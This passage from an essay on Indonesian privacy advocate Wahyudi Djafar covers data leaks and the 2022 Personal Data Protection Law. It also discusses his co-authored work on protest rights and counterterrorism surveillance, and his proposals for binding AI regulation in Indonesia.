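Several data leaks during the negotiations strengthened Djafar's point about public bodies. The first after his July interview involved e-HAC, a government health app. Speaking as a member of the coalition, he blamed the lack of a law for uncertainty about what data controllers and processors had to do, according to VOI's *Leaking E-HAC Application Data Is Evidence Of The Personal Data Protection Bill*.

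Less than three months later, on 13 October 2021, a user called C77 on RaidForums, a website where people traded stolen data, offered two files from the complaints database of the Indonesian Child Protection Commission (Komisi Perlindungan Anak Indonesia, or KPAI). The commission is a state body that takes complaints about violations of children's rights. The sample included names, identity numbers, phone numbers, addresses, dates of birth, religion and gender. A member of the commission confirmed the incident, and the National Cyber and Crypto Agency began to investigate.

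In VOI's *Data At KPAI Is Tampered With, ELSAM Asks For The PDP Bill* (2021), Djafar wanted the bill changed, not just passed quickly. The bill classed children's data as sensitive, so a controller could process it only under certain conditions, such as with the explicit consent of the person concerned. It was unclear whether a child still in the care of parents or guardians could give such consent, yet schools and other institutions had to process children's data. Djafar asked for separate rules based on the rights of the child.

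He also listed six duties that KPAI had as a data controller: to take responsibility for complying with the rules, keep its processing secure, record what it did with the data, keep the data confidential, report breaches, and assess the impact of its processing on data protection. The data also needed special safeguards because they concerned children. Djafar had few ways to hold the commission to these duties, since there was no general statute in force and no authority to check compliance.

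The PDP Law now contains all six duties. After a breach like the one at KPAI, the controller must notify the people affected and the data protection agency in writing within 72 hours. The notice must describe which data was exposed, when and how, and what the controller is doing about it. In serious cases the controller must also inform the public. Anyone whose data the controller mishandled may sue for damages.

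The law calls for "special" processing of children's data but does not explain what "special" means. It also requires the consent of a parent or guardian, which answers Djafar's question about who can agree on a child's behalf. That rule suits a school better than a complaints body, because the person accused in a complaint may well be the parent.

In January 2022 a seller called Astarte offered an even larger collection of data on RaidForums. The 720 gigabytes supposedly came from the Health Ministry and included test results, scans, photographs and hospital names for some 6 million Covid-19 patients. Indoleft's *House, government urged to ratify draft private data protection bill* (2022) reported that the coalition again urged the DPR and the government to pass the bill. In March the speaker of the DPR, Puan Maharani, put the bill among 13 priorities, according to VOI. Djafar, on behalf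 of the coalition, called for new dates for the talks, on condition that the public could take part and that the resulting law was good.

### The compromise of 2022

In his view, the first condition was not met. As the talks neared their end in September, he complained that lawmakers and the government were holding them behind closed doors. In The Jakarta Post's *House prepared to open up about data protection bill* (2022), he demanded that the DPR publish the draft before passing it.

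On 7 September, two days after he spoke, the two sides agreed to give the President control of the authority. Janti (2022) reported in *President to control new data protection agency* that the President would set up the agency and decide on its design, and that it would answer to him. It could make policy, investigate complaints, summon people, resolve disputes out of court and impose administrative sanctions, with the details to follow in a government regulation.

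The government had stopped insisting on placing the agency under the communications ministry, and the DPR had given up nearly everything meant to make the agency independent, including its own role in choosing the members, their fixed terms and the two-year deadline. Almasyhari, who had argued for independence the year before, now avoided the word because it was not in the bill. "Don't call it independent", said the communications minister, Johnny G. Plate, adding that the agency would be part of the executive.

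Djafar told Janti that the bill was "good enough" but not comprehensive, and that he doubted how well it would work. Like other critics, he found its basic principles acceptable but objected to the agency. He questioned whether it could penalise ministries if it had the same rank as one, and the bill did not specify how much autonomy it would have. He also found the rules on punishing public bodies unclear, whereas private individuals and companies clearly faced prison or fines for illegally collecting, using or selling data. He said the agency's strength would depend on the President's political will.

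Rizki Natakusumah, a member of Commission I, replied that the law bound every controller, public or private, and that the President would understand this when he designed the agency. He was right that the law's duties apply to ministries, but Djafar's question was about enforcement. The largest administrative fines under the PDP Law, for instance, are a percentage of annual income, which is a serious threat to a company but an odd way to punish a government department. The law allowed the President to create a strong agency but did not require him to.

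The DPR passed the bill on 20 September 2022, and it became Law No. 27 of 2022 on 17 October. Data controllers had two years to comply. When that period ended in October 2024, the agency to which they were legally required to report breaches did not yet exist. Article 58 requires a presidential regulation to govern the agency, and the government was still drafting it in 2025. In 2026 petitioners took Article 58 to the Constitutional Court.

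## Surveillance, protest and AI in his later work

While the DPR and the government argued over who should enforce the PDP Bill, Djafar returned to two subjects he had worked on as a litigator. He co-wrote an article on protest in 2021 and another on counterterrorism and privacy in 2022. Both articles are about how exceptional restrictions on a right become routine. In 2024 he joined the debate on Indonesia's first binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

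### Notice that works as a permit

Article 28E(3) of the Constitution guarantees freedom of assembly, and Law No. 9 of 1998 on expressing opinions in public sets the rules for protests. *Persoalan dan Konstruksi Norma Pengaturan Pembatasan Kebebasan Berkumpul Di Indonesia* ("Problems and Construction of the Norms Limiting Freedom of Assembly in Indonesia", 2021) compares those rules with international human rights law. Djafar wrote it with Mirza Satria Buana and Ellisa Vikalista, who were both at Lambung Mangkurat University in South Kalimantan. He was the second of the three authors, so it is hard to tell which arguments are his.

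The article builds on monitoring by a coalition for freedom of association, which recorded 133 violations or restrictions of the right to assemble between July 2018 and June 2019. Buana and colleagues write that restrictions became more repressive as the April 2019 elections approached, but their monthly figures don't show this. The count rose from 13 in July 2018 to 30 in September, and the remaining nine months had only 70 incidents in total. They also mention the protests against the Job Creation Law and police restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

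The 1998 law recognises only four kinds of event: demonstrations, public meetings, marches and open speaking platforms. Organisers must notify the police in writing at least three days beforehand, and the police give them a receipt. If the organisers don't give notice, the police may break up the event.

The law formally requires organisers only to inform the police, but Buana and colleagues argue that they need permission in practice, because an officer can withhold the receipt. The officer may say, sometimes on weak evidence, that the event would harm the public interest, and the organisers cannot appeal. Police can also stop campus discussions because nobody obtained a crowd permit. If notice were enough in practice, a peaceful protest could go ahead even when the police didn't respond.

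The three authors find that this arrangement also violates the principles of good administration in Indonesian law. It lacks legal certainty because the "notice" is in effect an approval with vague criteria, and it lacks openness because the procedure is too complicated for many people to use.

In their view, notice should mainly create duties for the police, who would use it to assess the risks and send a suitable number of officers. They would require notice only for gatherings that are large or likely to cause social friction. The UN Human Rights Committee had taken a similar position in its General Comment No. 37 of July 2020, which says that failure to notify the authorities does not in itself justify dispersing a protest.

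### When the police may step in

Much of the article applies the limitation test to protests. The legal basis for a restriction has to be a statute or a final court ruling that binds everyone. The police need evidence of a real threat to show that a restriction is necessary, and a minor breach of the rules is not enough to end an event. Someone who stays peaceful keeps the right to assemble even if others nearby turn violent, a point the article takes from a European Court of Human Rights case against Moldova. A government can't invoke national security to avoid embarrassment over its own wrongdoing.

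Buana and colleagues add two conditions of their own: restrictions must not simply serve the majority, and they must take account of minorities and vulnerable groups. For example, the police should not assume that a minority's protest disturbs public order just because the group's political views differ from those of the government or of most people.

They overstate the law when they say that international human rights law prohibits tear gas because the gas affects bystanders as well as violent protesters. General Comment No. 37 raises the same concern about bystanders but allows tear gas as a last resort, after a warning.

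The article proposes that Indonesian law should recognise three more kinds of assembly. Spontaneous protests would be exempt from the three days' notice requirement, as they are under an Armenian law of 2008, because people responding to a sudden political event can't give notice that early. Organisers would need to give notice only once for regular protests such as Aksi Kamisan, which victims of past human rights abuses and their families hold every Thursday in front of the presidential palace in Jakarta. Counter-protests would also be exempt, and the police would have to protect both sides, a duty the article illustrates with a case from Austria.

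The exemption for counter-protests is the least convincing proposal. Two hostile crowds in the same square are likely to cause friction, and the article accepts elsewhere that organisers of such events should give notice. A shorter notice period would probably have been better, since counter-protesters usually have to respond to an event only days away.

Most of the comparisons come from Europe. The authors chose former communist states such as Russia, Moldova and Georgia, along with Turkey, because they think these countries, like Indonesia, have kept repressive legal habits. This basis for comparison is sensible, but they wrongly list Belarus as a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Belarusian case they cite came from the UN Human Rights Committee.

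### Emergencies without an end

In 2022 Djafar and Muhamad Syauqillah published an article on privacy and national security in the Journal of Terrorism Studies. They accept that privacy and security have long been in conflict, but argue that new technology and more intensive counterterrorism have made the conflict worse.

They describe how a temporary power becomes permanent. A government first treats the fight against terrorism as a national emergency, which allows it to restrict rights it would otherwise have to respect. It then ranks security above civil liberties, including privacy. After a while, people come to see the restrictions as ordinary and lawful. To keep them legitimate, the government prolongs the emergency without a clear end date.

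Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to suspend some of its obligations, including those on privacy, when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Outside an emergency, each restriction has to pass the ordinary limitation test. A government that calls terrorism an emergency indefinitely therefore gets the looser standard without the intended time limit.

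Djafar and Syauqillah also argue that technology has changed the nature of intrusions on privacy. A state can now follow each person's movements and build a detailed profile of their life. Police once needed a team of officers to follow one suspect for a month. They can now use phone companies' location records to reconstruct a month of movements for millions of people, including those nobody suspected at the time. Rules written for tapping one person's telephone don't deal well with surveillance on this scale.

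They propose a balance between security and privacy that lawmakers adjust as technology changes. They write that the state must follow specific principles that protect basic rights and freedoms, even when fighting terrorism. Djafar had already asked for some rules of this kind in the wiretapping case. Applied to location records, the limitation test would require a statute specifying who may search them, for what purpose and for how long. It would also require some way to check that each search was necessary.

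*Strengthening Intelligence Surveillance as a Counterterrorism Measure in Indonesia and Canada* gives their concern some support. It finds that Indonesia's strong emphasis on national security can lead it to sacrifice part of the right to privacy.

A security official could reply that these safeguards assume the police already know whom to watch. Terrorists plan in secret, often in small groups, and the hardest task is to find people who have not yet attracted suspicion. If investigators need individual grounds before they look at any data, they may start too late. A fixed end date is also a problem, because small groups can keep forming for decades. The official could add that missing an attack does more harm than collecting data, since people die in the attack and most people whose data is collected never notice any harm.

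This is a serious objection, and the point about end dates is partly right. A lasting threat can justify lasting powers, but the government should then put them in ordinary legislation, where they have to pass the limitation test, instead of repeatedly extending an emergency. The DPR could also make the most intrusive powers expire unless it renewed them, so the government would regularly have to show that they were still useful.

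The case for searching everyone's data is weak because terrorists are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of Indonesia's roughly 275 million people were planning attacks, and a computer program flagged 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would find 990 plotters but also flag about 2.75 million innocent people. Investigators could narrow the list with other evidence, so the program might still help them. But they would be intruding on a huge number of people to find a few, which is hard to call proportionate unless more targeted methods have failed.

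Indonesia's experience with detention suggests that both sides are partly right. The country's more aggressive use of preventive detention since 2018 has helped reduce the threat of terrorism, but it has also increased distrust of the counterterrorism authorities, especially in conservative Islamic communities. Surveillance may not have the same effects, but if it also makes people less willing to talk to the police, investigators could lose some of the information they need.

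### Binding rules for AI

Indonesia's communications ministry issued the country's first national guidance on AI ethics in a circular on 19 December 2023. At a discussion at Gadjah Mada University (UGM) on 8 March 2024, deputy minister Nezar Patria acknowledged that the circular was not legally enforceable, according to UGM. The UGM Faculty of Philosophy (2024), which organised the event with the ministry and ELSAM, listed Djafar as a speaker, but the university's report does not quote him.

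He was more specific in May, at a Jakarta workshop where Patria said the government wanted to issue a ministerial or presidential regulation before the next administration took office. According to Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (2024), Djafar said such a regulation should cover general principles, industry development, risk categories, and the responsible institutions. He expected it to connect with existing statutes such as the PDP Law, which already lets people object to important decisions based solely on automated processing.

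He also argued on economic grounds that Indonesia should become part of the digital industry and not just a market for it, and he mentioned a duty on companies to train people in AI skills. This was a broader argument than his usual case for data protection, which rested mainly on constitutional rights.

On 26 June 2024 ELSAM presented its own recommendations to the ministry, which hoped to finish a ministerial regulation that year. *The Urgency of AI Regulation for Developing Countries* (Nugraha and Shinta D, 2024) reported that the recommendations ranged from definitions to sanctions. Djafar wanted a concrete definition of AI in line with those in other countries. The definition determines who has to comply. If it covers only systems that learn from data, a welfare office could avoid the rules by using a fixed scoring formula, but a very broad definition would cover ordinary spreadsheets.

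ELSAM also proposed a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules temporarily relaxed. The aim was to let people use AI without holding back innovation. The regulator can also learn how a system behaves before many people depend on it. But the regulator needs enough technical staff to supervise the tests, and in 2024 Indonesia still had not set up the agency that the PDP Law required.

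At the same event, Djafar called for rules that were "more binding", according to VOI's *ELSAM Submits AI Regulation Proposal That Is More Binded To Kominfo*. He pointed to bills in South Korea and Brazil and to the European Union's AI Act, which he called very comprehensive on enforcement and the responsibilities of those involved. He also noted that the UN General Assembly had urged states to prepare rules for responsible AI.

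A ministerial regulation would be an odd place for some of these rules. In the wiretapping case, Djafar had successfully argued that even a government regulation, which ranks higher, was too weak. That argument is consistent with AI rules that only impose duties on companies. But if the rules allowed the police to scan faces in a crowd, for instance, they would restrict the right to privacy and, by his argument, require a statute. Patria said in May that the government would discuss a law after issuing the regulation.

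The reports of these events do not quote Djafar on facial recognition or automated decisions, the uses of AI closest to his work on surveillance. Nugraha and Shinta D give their own views on facial recognition and government spying.

Microsoft took part in all three events. One of its directors spoke at the university, a vice-president spoke at the workshop in May, and VOI lists the company among the organisers of the June event. Microsoft builds AI systems, so it has useful knowledge of them, but it also has an interest in how strict the rules are. The discussions therefore included industry as well as civil society and the government, though this doesn't show that Microsoft influenced ELSAM's proposals.

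The regulation took much longer than planned. The ministry completed a draft AI roadmap in August 2025, but in October it postponed publication to early 2026 (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move*). Meutya Hafid, the former chair of Commission I and by then the minister, said the government would begin with ethics, safety and security, and that ministries and agencies would then write their own guidelines. That approach may suit a technology with so many uses, but it could also produce the kind of scattered rules that Djafar had criticised in data protection.

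In August 2026 the regulation was still pending. Kurniawan (2026) reported in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* that officials said it would require human oversight and put extra duties on higher-risk uses. Djafar had asked for risk categories two years earlier, but so had many others, and the EU's AI Act already used them.

Djafar was still ELSAM's executive director at the time of the June 2024 discussion. It is unclear how long he stayed in the post or what he has done since.
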